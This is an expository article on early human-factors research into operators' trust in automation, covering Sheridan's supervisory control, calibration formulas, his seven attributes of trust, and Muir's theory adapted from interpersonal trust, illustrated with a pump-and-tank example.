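# Early research on operator trust in automation and complacency

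## Why did trust matter once computers controlled the process?

Trust in automation is a topic in human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together. Automation here means any machine or program that does a task a person would otherwise do, such as an airliner's autopilot or a boiler's temperature controller. In the 1980s, a small group of engineers and psychologists in the United States and Canada began to ask how the people who oversee such machines decide how much to rely on them, and whether they decide well. The group was concerned with machines that flew passengers and ran nuclear plants, where relying on automation too much or too little could be costly or fatal.

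Trust became a question because the operator's job had changed. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) describes three waves of work since the Second World War. Researchers first studied the design of dials and levers, then manual control, in which a person and a machine form a loop and the person steers continuously. When computers took over the steering, the person who used to turn the valve watched a computer turn it. In this newer job, which engineers call supervisory control, a person plans the work, instructs and monitors the computer that controls the process, and sometimes overrides it. The name comes from an analogy with human staff, in which a supervisor gives general directives and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and send back summaries.

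Operators were kept on because the common view in 1984 was that people were far better than any computer at handling non-routine situations. This was partly because nobody could write down the equations and goals for such situations in advance. But Wiener and Curry (1980) observed in *Flight-Deck Automation* that papers on automation usually paired this remark with another, that people are not very good at monitoring and tend to miss critical signals. The operator was therefore there to handle rare problems but had to monitor for them, which people do badly.

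### A pump and its supervisor

In a simple automated process, a pump fills a tank while a sensor measures the water level. A computer controller compares the reading with a target, called the set point, and speeds up or slows down the pump's motor. This cycle of measuring and correcting is called a control loop, and it runs without human help. An operator in a control room sees the level on a screen and can change the set point, or switch the controller off and run the motor by hand.

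The pump meets Sheridan and Hennessy's strict definition of supervisory control because the computer acts on fresh information from the tank. They also allow a broader sense, in which the computer only translates the supervisor's commands. If she asks for 500 litres, this second kind of controller runs the motor for the time that should take, without measuring the tank. If the pipe leaks, the strict kind pumps harder, while the translating kind stops on schedule with the tank half empty. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that the supervisor may not know which kind she has, since she sees and acts only through the computer.

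Her work runs in a cycle of five functions:

- **Plan.** She decides that the tank must be full by six in the morning, and in what circumstances the pump should shut down.
- **Instruct.** She enters the level and the starting time.
- **Monitor.** She watches the pump run and makes small adjustments to the set point.
- **Intervene.** She breaks into the loop, stops the pump or takes over by hand.
- **Learn.** She notices that the level overshoots on cold mornings, and plans differently next time.

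The steps of the cycle repeat at different intervals. The operator monitors and adjusts at very short intervals, returns to giving new instructions after an intervention at longer ones, and only slowly applies what she learns to her plans. The list of functions also varied. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, counted six, with discovering that the computer has failed or finished as a separate step. Sheridan also listed six in a short undated statement in *Automation*, but there the added step was diagnosing the problem. In both lists, the added step comes between monitoring and intervening.

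The operator most needs an opinion of the controller when she monitors it and when she intervenes. She can plan and instruct largely from what she knows about tanks and water. But to monitor, she has to decide how often to check the controller, and to intervene, she has to decide that it will not recover without her. She has to make both decisions before she can see how the controller will perform.

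Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, described normal supervision as essentially a search task in which the operator scans many readings to check that each is within tolerance. A large power station may have thousands of displays and controls, but for practical purposes a person can take in only one reading at a time, so while she is looking at the pump she cannot check anything else. To work out how often she should look, Moray started from a theorem of communication engineering. If a signal contains nothing faster than W cycles per second, an observer must sample it 2W times per second to follow it. For example, if the water level's fastest rise and fall takes ten minutes, a look every five minutes is enough.

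That answer depends only on the water, though, and following the water is the controller's job. The supervisor is looking for a failure of the controller, so it matters how likely she thinks a failure is. Moray cites a 1970 analysis by Sheridan which showed that an optimal interval between looks exists once each look has a cost and the operator can extrapolate from the last one. A toy calculation, much cruder than Sheridan's problem, shows where her opinion of the machine comes in. Let a look cost c, let an unnoticed failure cost d per hour, and let failures occur at a rate of λ per hour. If she looks every T hours, she pays c/T per hour for looking. A failure goes unnoticed for T/2 hours on average, so she also pays about λdT/2 per hour in damage. The total is smallest when

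T = √(2c / λd).

With c = 1, d = 50 and one failure in every 100 hours, she should look every two hours. With one failure in every 400 hours, she should look every four. She may have a fair idea of c and d, but she does not know the failure rate λ and can learn little about it from a month without trouble, so she has to estimate it. That estimate is close to what researchers came to call her trust. Operators seem to behave roughly this way. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that people running a simulated pasteurization plant more often monitored the automation they distrusted.

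Deciding whether to intervene requires the same kind of guess, under more pressure. Moray defined a failure as a lasting change that keeps a system's output out of range for long enough to need outside help. The operator has to judge how long is long enough. If the level in a tank drops by twenty centimetres, the controller may already be speeding up the motor to correct it. The tank will run dry if the operator waits and the controller is broken. But if she takes over while the controller is coping, she takes on a job the machine was doing properly when she has other things to watch.

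Reports from airline cockpits show that a competent crew can fail to monitor automation, or can notice a problem and still act late. In one report that Wiener and Curry reprint, an aircraft on autopilot met a bend in the glidepath, the radio beam that guides a landing, at 500 feet and pitched sharply down. The pilot was fully aware of this but did not react until only a very low pull-up could save the approach. In another, an aircraft turned the wrong way over a checkpoint. The crew noticed at once, but the aircraft had turned more than 45 degrees before the pilot acted. In December 1972, the crew of an Eastern Airlines jet near Miami were working on a faulty landing-gear light when their autopilot disengaged, and they flew into the ground without noticing the descent. These cases cannot show that the pilots trusted automation too much, because nobody measured trust. The Miami crew were also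 distracted, and Wiener and Curry admit that they lacked the details to separate equipment faults from wrong expectations in the shorter reports.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Everyday speech uses "trust" for several things that can occur separately in a control room. *Trust in automation*, a widely used 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as the operator's attitude that the automation will help her reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she stands to lose something. Trustworthiness is how well the machine deserves to be trusted. Reliance is what the operator does, such as leaving the pump on automatic.

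Not everyone separates trust from behaviour. Sheridan (2019), in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation*, notes that the field has no agreed definition of trust and that people often confuse a machine's measurable trustworthiness with the user's trust in it. Yet his own definition counts using the automation as one measure of trust. Lee and See have a good reason for excluding behaviour. An operator may use a machine because she is overworked, or because she doubts her own ability to do the task by hand (the literature calls her belief in that ability self-confidence), and someone who equates use with trust cannot tell these causes apart.

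The pump controller's trustworthiness, the operator's trust in it and her reliance on it can each change while the other two stay the same. If the float in the level sensor begins to stick, the controller becomes less trustworthy, but an operator who has not noticed trusts it as before and leaves it running. If the float is sound but a colleague tells her about a flood at another plant, her trust drops although her own controller is as good as it was yesterday. With a dozen other alarms to deal with, she leaves the pump on automatic anyway, so her reliance does not change. On a quiet afternoon, she might switch a controller she trusts completely to manual to stay in practice. Wiener and Curry found that many flight crew members regularly turned off the autopilot to preserve their flying skills, which was not a sign of distrust.

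Calibration is the match between trust and trustworthiness. An operator overtrusts a machine when she trusts it more than it deserves, and undertrusts it when she trusts it less (Lee and See call this distrust). Because calibration depends on the machine as well as the person, it can fail without any change in the person. The operator with the sticking float was well calibrated on Monday and overtrusted her pump on Tuesday, though she had done and thought nothing different. Poor calibration can also go unnoticed. An overtrusted controller may run for a year without a fault, and no one could tell its operator from a well-calibrated one by reading that year's logbook.

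Lee and See draw calibration as a diagonal line on a graph of a person's trust against a machine's capability. Overtrust lies above the line and undertrust below it. Comparing them this way requires a shared scale. The graph alone cannot show whether an operator's trust rating of seven out of ten is a good match for a controller that works 95 per cent of the time.

Trust and reliance differ in practice as well as in definition. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that had measured both and found that the correlation across people was on average quite low, so those who trust automation more do not necessarily depend on it more. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, tested seventeen military aviators in a simulator where they could hand any of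 four tasks to automation that worked either 70 or 90 per cent of the time. The aviators filled in one questionnaire on their general readiness to trust technology and another, after each trial, on their trust in this system. Neither score predicted how they used the automation, but the kind of task and the workload did. Under heavier workload, they more often followed the system's prompts to switch automation on. Seventeen people are too few to rule out a modest link, but the result fits the wider literature.

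Trust and use can be weakly correlated across operators but strongly connected within each one. Two operators may use the pump differently for many reasons, yet each may rely on it more in the weeks when she trusts it more. To find out, a researcher has to follow the same operators over time while the machine gets better or worse, as some of the early experiments did.

### The researchers and their questions

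Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, asked how well the operator's picture of a process matches the process itself. By March 1984 he was calling this match "calibration", and he remarked that both people and machines can act with certainty and be wrong. He also chaired the workshop that led to his 1984 report with Hennessy, which argued that operators can divide work correctly between themselves and a machine only if they have an accurate idea of how trustworthy it is.

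Neville Moray wrote his 1980 report at MIT and was at the University of Toronto by the time of the workshop. He asked how a person who can look at only one thing at a time should divide their attention among many instruments. Bonnie Muir, working with him at Toronto, asked what trust in a machine consists of and whether theories about trust between people applied to it. *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* (1996) reports the experiments in which she and Moray tested her answer on a simulated process plant.

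Moray later moved to the University of Illinois, where he supervised John Lee's doctoral work. Lee wanted to know when operators switch between automatic and manual control, and whether their trust in the controller and their self-confidence together explain those switches.

Earl Wiener, of the University of Miami, came to the subject from aviation. He and Renwick Curry of NASA thought the question for designers had become whether a cockpit function should be automated, rather than whether it could be. They also asked whether a person who only monitors a system detects its failures better or worse than one who is actively flying. Another question was whether moderately reliable equipment might be more dangerous than plainly unreliable equipment, because it seems highly reliable and leaves the operator unprepared when it fails. Later researchers studied that danger under the name of complacency,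 which roughly means checking a machine less than its risk of failure warrants.

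## How did Sheridan and his colleagues make trust an engineering variable?

Engineers can work with a quantity once they can define it, measure it, and say what affects it and what it affects. In the early 1970s hardly anyone had tried to do this for an operator's trust in a machine. Lee and See list several laboratory studies as evidence that trust is a meaningful way to describe how people deal with automation, the oldest from 1973 (by Halpin, Johnson and Thornberry) and the next from 1989. In 1975 Sheridan suggested that trust might govern relations between people and automation much as it does between people. But *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*, a 2003 literature review by Kelly, Boardman and colleagues for the European air traffic management (ATM) agency EUROCONTROL, dates the start of experimental research to Muir's doctoral work in the 1980s.

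The main advance in between was theoretical and came out of Sheridan's workshop, where nine specialists met for two days in Sarasota, Florida, in February 1983. Moray and Curry attended, as did Baruch Fischhoff, a psychologist who studied how well people judge the limits of their own knowledge. Each participant had written a short paper, and Sheridan and Hennessy merged the papers and the discussion into one report, so it is hard to tell who contributed which idea. The part on trust is less than two pages long and rests on almost no data, but it sets out what a theory of trust would have to explain.

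### Trust in the workshop report

An operator's trust in the controller to carry out an order depends largely on what she can find out through the computer, especially when something has gone wrong. If she does not trust the controller, she may spend a lot of extra time checking its low-level functions, even when it deserves her trust. Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that an operator's behaviour depends on how trustworthy she perceives the machine to be, not on how trustworthy it actually is. If an engineer fits a better valve to a pump, for example, the operator will do just as much checking until she learns of the improvement.

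Beyond some point, they added, the operator will prefer to do the task herself, and will be more efficient at it too. An example with invented numbers shows how this can be true even when the machine is good. Suppose that running a pump by hand takes 20 minutes of her attention in every hour, and that each check on the automatic controller takes one minute. If she checks every ten minutes, checking takes six minutes an hour, and the controller saves her fourteen. If she distrusts the same controller and checks every two minutes, checking takes 30 minutes an hour, and she would do better to run the pump by hand. Some paper-mill operators did reject their automatic controllers, as Lee and See note, although distrust is only one possible reason.

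Sheridan and Hennessy gave trust two dimensions: how predictable the consequences of an action are, and how desirable they are. A tank controller that always overfills by ten centimetres behaves undesirably but predictably, so the operator can set the target ten centimetres lower. She cannot correct in this way for a controller that fills the tank correctly on most nights and floods the floor on others. Kelly and colleagues discuss a real case from air traffic control, short-term conflict alert, a program that warns controllers when two aircraft may come too close to each other. Air traffic controllers came to accept and rely on it despite its known reliability problems. The reviewers suggest that controllers will trust an imperfect tool if they understand its limits and can see its benefits. This explanation fits the two dimensions well, but it is an interpretation of survey answers and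 operating experience, not an experimental finding.

An operator has to judge a system's reports about itself as well as its performance. She may trust the pump but doubt the high-water alarm. Other questions on the workshop's list were whether an emergency system will work when needed, whether the operator can push the equipment a little further, and what will happen if maintenance is late. A record of past failures doesn't help much with any of these questions, because the emergency system has hardly ever run and nobody has tried the equipment beyond its usual limits. The operator has to extrapolate, and two operators with the same logbook could reasonably disagree.

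Engineers had the most to gain from the workshop's next claim, that measuring an operator's trust would make her performance easier to predict. The only example of such a measure in Sheridan and Hennessy is whether she diagnoses situations as emergencies. This is a weak measure of trust, since an operator may declare few emergencies because she trusts the plant or because nobody has taught her to recognise one. Diagnosing emergencies is also part of her performance, so using it to predict performance comes close to predicting performance from itself.

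They thought that better diagnostic displays or better training might help an operator who consistently trusted a system too much or too little. They expected trust to become more appropriate over time as long as the system gave reasonable feedback. Where it did not, designers should make the system's performance easier to see. Equipment that rarely fails gives little feedback of this kind. Later experiments on identifying friend and foe in combat, which Kelly and colleagues summarise, give the remedy some support. Dzindolet and her co-workers told university students about the conditions in which an automated aid was likely to make errors, and the students did the task better as a result.

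Sheridan and Hennessy return to trust when they discuss how supervisory control fails, and there they treat the operator as a component of a control loop. If she acts too seldom or too weakly, the process drifts faster than she corrects it. If she acts too often or too forcefully, she adds disturbances and can make the process unstable. For example, if the level in a tank takes five minutes to respond to a new set point, an operator who changes the set point every minute is reacting to a level that does not yet reflect her earlier changes. She therefore overcorrects, and the level can swing more and more widely.

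They gave trust as one of several causes of each error. The operator may act too seldom because the system has always done well, or too often because it has failed before. An operator who acts too seldom may also have forgotten to act, or may be unable to cope and want to avoid responsibility. One who acts too often may not understand what the system would do if she left it alone, or may just like to be involved.

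The report's editors called a system transparent if users could see through the displays to its workings and so form a correct picture of the situation, but cautioned that showing an operator more of these workings would not necessarily make her trust the system more. This makes sense if the aim is appropriate trust, since a clearer view of a poor controller ought to lower her trust in it. Because too much detail can also overwhelm an operator, they proposed two kinds of display, one that shows the details directly and another in which the computer summarises them, acting as an "honest and trustworthy broker". The operator then has to decide whether to trust the broker. Designers must also decide how far they trust the computer and the operator, because their choice of displays and procedures depends on it.

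### Novices who chose the computer

Sheridan and Hennessy expected novices to distrust a new system and thought this distrust was usually appropriate, partly because novices are themselves unreliable. They also cited a contrary result from W. T. Wood's 1982 master's thesis at MIT. Wood offered relatively inexperienced operators a computer algorithm that would perform a task for them, and found that they might choose the computer even though readily available evidence showed that they could do the task better and faster themselves.

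The title of Wood's thesis refers to machine aids in "dynamic multi-task environments" and to a comparison with an optimal model. Sheridan's laboratory had been studying such environments for several years. *Automation, Supervisory Control and Workload in Flight Management* (Sheridan, 1983) summarised earlier experiments by M. K. Tulga in which blocks moved across a screen towards a deadline. Each block stood for a task and shrank while the subject kept a cursor on it. New blocks kept arriving, so the subject had to choose which one to work on, and Tulga compared these choices with those of an algorithm that calculated the best order. Subjects reported more mental workload as the load increased, until they could no longer keep up. As the load increased beyond that point, their ratings fell, as though they had begun to care less about falling behind.

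Wood's result does not fit two of the workshop's expectations, because his novices did not avoid the unfamiliar machine and kept choosing it despite evidence that they outperformed it. The result is less of a problem for the central claim that perception drives behaviour, since the novices may have believed that the computer was better. They may also have lacked confidence in themselves, or wanted less to do, which would not be surprising if their task was anything like Tulga's. Their choice alone does not show which explanation is right. The workshop report describes the result in one sentence and omits the number of operators and the size of the performance difference, so the result is a reason to doubt a general rule about novices but is not enough to establish a new one.

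### Calibration as a number

The workshop's participants thought that trust probably had many ingredients, and that one was statistical confidence in what a part of the system will do. In a separate report, dated March 1984, Sheridan showed how to quantify the accuracy of such beliefs. He defined his measures for the knowledge held in "internal models" (an operator's mental picture of a process or a computer's stored representation of it), not for ratings of trust.

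Sheridan first measured the amount of knowledge in a model by how far the model narrows down the possibilities. If a process can be in any of sixteen states and the operator has no idea which, her uncertainty is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If she is sure of one state, she has 4 bits of knowledge. If she gives one state a probability of one half and two others a quarter each, 1.5 bits of uncertainty remain and she has 2.5 bits of knowledge. Because this formula contains only her beliefs, Sheridan needed a second quantity, calibration, to compare them with a reference, which could be the truth or what another person or computer believes.

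Let p be the probability that the operator gives to a state and q the probability in the reference. Sheridan offered two measures, each of which adds up a term for every possible state:

Chi-square form: C = Σ (q − p)² / p

Relative entropy: C = Σ q log₂ (q / p)

Both measure miscalibration, as Sheridan remarked of the chi-square form. They equal zero when the operator's belief matches the reference and grow as the two diverge. Both become infinite if the operator assigns zero probability to something that can happen. Sheridan thought this was reasonable. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, no evidence can raise a probability that starts at zero. If an operator who was certain that her controller could not fail reasoned by this rule, she would explain away every failure she saw.

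The following example is an illustration and does not come from Sheridan's report. A controller fills the tank correctly 90 per cent of the time. One operator believes that it succeeds 99 per cent of the time, and another believes 81 per cent. Each is wrong by nine percentage points. There are two possible states, success and failure, so the chi-square form has two terms:

Believed 0.99: 0.09² / 0.99 + 0.09² / 0.01 ≈ 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.82

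Believed 0.81: 0.09² / 0.81 + 0.09² / 0.19 ≈ 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05

The overconfident operator's score is more than fifteen times as bad as her colleague's. Relative entropy gives a smaller gap in the same direction, about 0.21 bits for her and 0.04 for her colleague. Both measures rate her worse because she expects one failure in a hundred fillings and gets ten, which is ten times what she expected, while her colleague expects nineteen and gets ten, about half. The overconfident operator also has more knowledge in Sheridan's sense (0.92 bits, against 0.53 for someone who holds the correct belief), which shows why Sheridan needed the second quantity.

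The formula penalises near-certainty in either direction, not overtrust in particular. With two states, the chi-square form simplifies to (q − p)² / p(1 − p), and the denominator is small whenever p, the operator's estimate, is close to 0 or 1. If a controller works only 10 per cent of the time, an operator who believes the figure is 1 per cent scores 0.82, while one who believes it is 19 per cent, and so overrates the controller, scores 0.05. The penalty falls more heavily on overtrust in the first example because the controller there usually works, as most installed automation does.

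The measures also do not account for consequences. Sheridan pointed out that his measure of knowledge leaves out the meaning of the different states, and the same is true of his two formulas for calibration. An operator who underestimates the risk of a small spill gets the same score as one who underestimates the risk of an explosion by the same amount. In the workshop's terms, the formulas cover predictability but not desirability. Sheridan did not insist on these formulas, and allowed that calibration might also mean the average distance between belief and truth, the spread of the errors, or an ordinary correlation.

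A researcher needs a value for p to use either formula, and Sheridan and Hennessy proposed a way to get one in the workshop report. They suggested asking operators how likely each system response is after each possible action, then comparing the answers with what happens. An operator who makes many confident predictions that turn out wrong is overconfident and needs better training or information. By then, the US Weather Service had been collecting such judgements from its forecasters for about fifteen years and had given them modest feedback on their accuracy. Combined with Sheridan's formulas, the method would provide the shared scale that ordinary trust ratings lack. However, it would measure only expectations about performance, which are one part of trust, and it would work best where failures happen often enough for researchers to estimate their true rate.

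Sheridan also proposed a way to study how well people predict their own success. It uses a graph from signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell two things apart from her general readiness to say yes. Before each attempt at a task, the operator predicts whether she will succeed. If she predicts success before 90 per cent of the attempts that go well and 20 per cent of those that go badly, she is good at telling them apart. A colleague who predicts success before 90 per cent of both is confident but cannot tell them apart. The graph shows confidence along one diagonal and accuracy along the other, so the two can be read separately. Sheridan presented this as an idea to pursue and reported no results.

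Lee and See later drew a similar distinction in the theory of trust, between calibration and "resolution", which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If an operator gives each of the ten controllers in her plant a 90 per cent chance of working, when their real figures range from 80 to 100, she may be right on average, but she can't use her trust to decide which of them to watch.

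### Seven attributes of trust

In a 1988 paper on military command and control systems, Sheridan broke trust down into seven attributes. Kelly and colleagues report his claim that these would let researchers define trust operationally (by the procedure used to measure it), measure it and model it. In 2019 Sheridan divided the list in two. He wrote that five of the attributes are properties of the automation and make up its trustworthiness, while the other two, familiarity and dependence, are attributes of the user's trust. He called all seven "conceivably measurable" by objective means, but acknowledged that this was a concept paper without data. The last column of the table illustrates what someone might measure on the pump.

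| Attribute | Meaning | Belongs to | Possible measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical reliability | The automation makes few errors | Automation | Failures per thousand fillings |
| Usefulness | It does what matters most, weighing benefits against costs | Automation | Value of the labour saved, less the cost of spills |
| Robustness | It can handle variations of the task | Automation | Success rate in cold weather or with another liquid |
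| Understandability | It reveals how and why it does what it does | Automation | How often operators correctly predict its next action |
| Explication of intent | It shows the user what it will do next | Automation | Share of its actions that it announces beforehand |
| Familiarity | The user knows it from past experience | User | Hours of use |
| Dependence | The user depends on it, compared with other ways of doing the task | User | Share of fillings left to the automation |

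Reliability can be measured by counting successes and failures, but this works badly for equipment that rarely operates. Sheridan's example is the mechanism that drops control rods into a nuclear reactor in an emergency. He considers reliability critical for this mechanism and nearly all the other attributes irrelevant. Suppose a plant tests it once a month for ten years and it works all 120 times. A mechanism that fails once in every forty uses would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of producing that record. Operators therefore cannot determine the mechanism's reliability precisely from experience, and they have to rely partly on engineering analysis and on the word of the people who built it.

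Familiarity and announcements of intent are easy to log, although an operator may not notice or understand an announcement. The measure of robustness depends on which variations the tester thinks of trying. To measure usefulness, someone has to decide how many spills an hour of saved labour is worth, and a plant manager and an operator may disagree. Sheridan lists understandability as a property of the automation, but the measurement in the table's last column is a test of operators, and an experienced engineer would score higher than a newcomer on the same machine. He also observes that only a narrow subset of users will be competent to understand any particular type of automation. It seems better to treat understandability as a relation between a machine and a particular group of users.

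Dependence, as the table measures it, is reliance rather than trust. An operator who has no other way to fill the tank depends completely on the controller, whether or not she trusts it. Familiarity is also distinct from trust, since long experience of a bad machine ought to make her trust it less. Of the two attributes that Sheridan places on the side of trust, familiarity can therefore raise or lower it, and dependence may or may not follow from it.

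He offers no formula for combining the seven into a single figure either, and says that their importance depends entirely on the context. For example, someone may return an espresso machine because the instructions are baffling, even if it makes coffee reliably. He also compares his list with the six attributes that Muir and Moray used in their experiments, and finds that they mostly agree. Some of the matches are loose, such as "dependability" with usefulness, and he concedes that other people could argue that the terms mean different things.

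Kelly and colleagues judged in 2003 that Sheridan's claim about defining, measuring and modelling trust had largely held up, but they also reported that researchers most often measured trust by asking operators to rate it. They describe trust as an intervening variable, an internal state that lies between the conditions a person faces and what she does, and that researchers have to infer. Most of Sheridan's seven attributes describe those conditions, and dependence describes what the person does, so a researcher could measure all seven and still have to ask the operator how much she trusts the machine. EUROCONTROL's *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003), a companion volume under the same main title, introduced an index of air traffic controllers' trust nineteen years after the workshop report called for a measure.

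## What was Muir's theory of trust, and how was trust to be calibrated?

Bonnie Muir set out to explain how an operator comes to trust a machine, which Sheridan's list of seven attributes does not do. She proposed her explanation in *Trust Between Humans and Machines, and the Design of Decision Aids* (1987), a year before his list appeared, and developed it in *Trust in Automation. Part I* (1994). A decision aid is a program that advises a person but leaves the decision to them. Nobody had a theory of trust in such programs, so Muir started from theories of trust between people and asked how far she could extend them to machines.

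Muir combined two earlier accounts of trust. The sociologist Bernard Barber had described what people expect of those they trust, and the psychologists John Rempel, John Holmes and Mark Zanna had described how trust develops in close relationships.

### Two theories of trust between people

Barber (1983) treated trust as a set of expectations. Jieun Lee (2020), in *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*, lists three of them (she is not the John Lee who studied under Moray). The most general is persistence, the expectation that the natural and moral orders will continue, so that water will not run uphill, human bodies will keep working as usual, and most people will behave decently. Technical competence is the expectation that someone can do the job, as when a patient expects a surgeon to operate well. Fiduciary responsibility is the expectation that people with a duty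 to others will put those others' interests before their own. A skilled surgeon who recommends operations because they pay well meets the second expectation but not the third.

Muir divided the competence of machines further, using the engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction between three kinds of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour is practised routine. Rule-based behaviour is applying a known procedure to a familiar situation. Knowledge-based behaviour is reasoning from an understanding of the system when no procedure fits. An operator might trust an aid to read its sensors and apply the shutdown rules, yet ignore its advice about a fault nobody foresaw.

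In the theory Rempel, Holmes and Zanna published in 1985, trust between partners begins with predictability, which depends on how consistently the other person has behaved. Dependability comes next and concerns the partner's character rather than particular acts. Faith goes beyond the evidence to situations the couple has not yet faced. For example, a woman notices that her partner always phones when he is late, concludes that he is considerate, and comes to believe that he would look after her if she fell ill.

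Muir hypothesized that trust in an unfamiliar machine grows in the same order. The operator first sees that the machine acts consistently in a given situation, then comes to rely on the machine as a whole, and finally expects it to perform well in conditions she has never seen. The last step matters most for equipment that rarely operates, such as the control-rod mechanism in Sheridan's example. Jieun Lee reports that Muir and Moray found the reverse order when they tested the hypothesis.

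### One decision aid, fifteen expectations

Muir crossed the two theories in a table, with Barber's expectations as rows and the three stages as columns. She divided persistence into physical, biological and moral orders, so the table has five rows and fifteen cells. Her entries are abstract. For example, those for competence progress from predictable behaviour to a dependable nature to the belief that the dependability will last.

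The version below applies each cell to one imaginary decision aid. The program reads pressure and flow sensors along a hot-water pipe and advises the operator whether the pipe is leaking and whether to stop the pump.

| She expects | Predictability (acts so far) | Dependability (lasting character) | Faith (new conditions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence of the physical order | Leaks have always changed the pressure or the flow | Water obeys fixed laws, so a leak must leave some trace | The same laws will hold at pressures the plant has never reached |
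| Persistence of the biological order | Staff who stood clear of hot leaks came to no harm | Human skin tolerates heat up to a roughly fixed limit, so a safe distance exists | That limit will protect next year's staff too |
| Persistence of the moral order | The engineers who maintain the aid have dealt honestly with operators | They are honest people | They will stay honest if the plant changes hands |
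| Technical competence | The aid has flagged the leaks that fitters later found | It is a sound leak detector on every stretch of pipe | It will detect a kind of leak that the plant has never had |
| Fiduciary responsibility | It has advised a stop whenever staff were at risk, even at a cost in output | Its design puts safety ahead of output | It will put safety first in an emergency that its designers did not foresee |

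The competence and responsibility rows can explain why an operator trusts one aid and not another. The physical and biological rows cannot, because they describe things that every operator takes for granted and would be almost the same for any aid in the plant. She can check the first column against a logbook, but she has to infer the second and cannot test the third until the new conditions arrive.

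Muir's later work with Moray included a simpler model of overall trust. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), in *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, describe it as additive, with six components: predictability, dependability, faith, competence, responsibility and reliability. Persistence has gone, and reliability is new. An additive model has the general form

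Trust = w₁P + w₂D + w₃F + w₄C + w₅R + w₆L

where each capital letter is the operator's rating of one component (L stands for reliability) and each w is the weight of that component.

Adding the components loses the crossing, because a single rating of dependability does not distinguish a dependable skill from a dependable concern for safety. It also lets a high rating on one component offset a low rating on another. If all six weights are equal and the operator gives the leak aid ten out of ten for everything except competence, where she gives it zero, her average is still 8.3, even though nobody should trust such an aid. Giving competence a larger weight reduces the problem, and this seems justified because competence was the main basis of operators' ratings in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*.

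### Can a machine have responsibilities?

Barber's idea of responsibility assumes that the trusted person has interests and sets them aside. A surgeon could profit from an unnecessary operation, and his patient trusts him not to perform one. A leak aid gains nothing from either answer, so it has no interests to set aside. On this objection, the last row of the table mistakenly treats a machine as the kind of thing that can have interests. Muir's wording makes the problem worse, because her entries for the moral order describe "humans and computers" as good and decent by nature.

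One reply is that the expectation is about people. Jieun Lee reports that Muir took responsibility to mean the expectation that human motives are reliable. When an operator expects the aid to put safety first, she is trusting the engineers who wrote it and the managers who chose its settings. John Lee and Moray moved the theory in this direction in 1992 by replacing predictability, dependability and faith with performance, process and purpose. Purpose here means what the designers built the machine to do, so a machine can have a purpose without having motives.

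A different reply is that a machine can work for or against someone's interests without having any itself. Suppose the plant's owner sets the leak aid to ignore small leaks because each stop costs money. The aid is consistent and does what the owner wants, but the operator who works beside the pipe has good reason to stay alert when it reports no leak. If competence were all she could trust in a machine, she would have to call the aid incompetent, but a better sensor would not solve her problem.

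A critic could answer that the aid is competent at protecting output but not staff, and that the operator only needs to know about the staff. That is enough for her to decide whether to rely on the aid, but someone who wants to repair her trust also has to know whether to change the sensor or the setting.

People do ask about the intentions behind technology. In *Calibrating Trust Between Humans and Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Ingram (2023) ran focus groups on social media and other online services, and unclear intentions emerged as one of the themes. But those services depend on users' personal information, so their interests can conflict with those of their users more obviously than a pump designer's do. Muir and Moray expected competence to fit machines better than responsibility. Dropping the responsibility row from the theory loses little when a plant's owner, designer and operator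 want the same thing, but the row is necessary when their interests diverge.

### How far does the rest of the analogy hold?

Jian and colleagues noted that researchers had borrowed ideas about trust between people without checking whether trust in machines was the same. They asked 120 students to rate how closely 96 words related to trust or distrust. Some students rated the words for trust between people, others for trust in automated systems, and others for trust in general. "Trustworthy", "loyalty" and "reliability" were among the five highest-rated words both for trust between people and for trust in automated systems. The other two were "honesty" and "integrity" for people, and "honor" and "familiarity" for automated systems.

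Another thirty participants, ten for each kind of trust, then rated how similar thirty of the words were, comparing them in pairs. The orderings for people and for machines had a rank correlation of 0.89. This supports Muir's starting point less strongly than it appears to, because the published groupings put all fifteen distrust words at one end and all fifteen trust words at the other. Two lists that shared only this division, with the words in each half in random order, would still correlate at about 0.75 on average. The study also tested students' understanding of words rather than operators' behavior. A student who links "loyalty" with automated systems may only be carrying over what the word "trust" means elsewhere.

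Kelly and colleagues found some evidence that air traffic controllers do not think in terms of trusting their equipment, which to them either works or does not. The word "trust" did not appear in any of the British reports on the conflict alert program that controllers had come to rely on. These findings suggest that predictability and competence cover most of what concerns controllers, though they may still have trust in Muir's sense, since people can hold an expectation without naming it.

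Rempel has since revised his view of the construct that Muir borrowed. In *A Journey to Understand Trust in Interpersonal Relationships*, written forty years after the original study, he calls that study seriously under-powered by current standards and its results preliminary. He now presents predictability, dependability (which he calls reliability) and faith as levels of abstraction in what a person expects, from particular acts up to a general sense of security. He adds that there is still little research on how trust develops. Muir's three columns may therefore describe operators' expectations well, even if trust does not develop from predictability through dependability to faith.

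Rempel's current definition of trust makes the idea easier to apply to machines. He defines the core of trust as how certain a person is that an expectation will come true. The possible objects of trust are then "virtually limitless", and his examples include self-driving cars and artificial intelligence. But so broad a definition leaves out most of what was specific to couples. Under it, an operator who trusts a pump is confident that the pump will work as expected, and the theory of close relationships adds little to that description.

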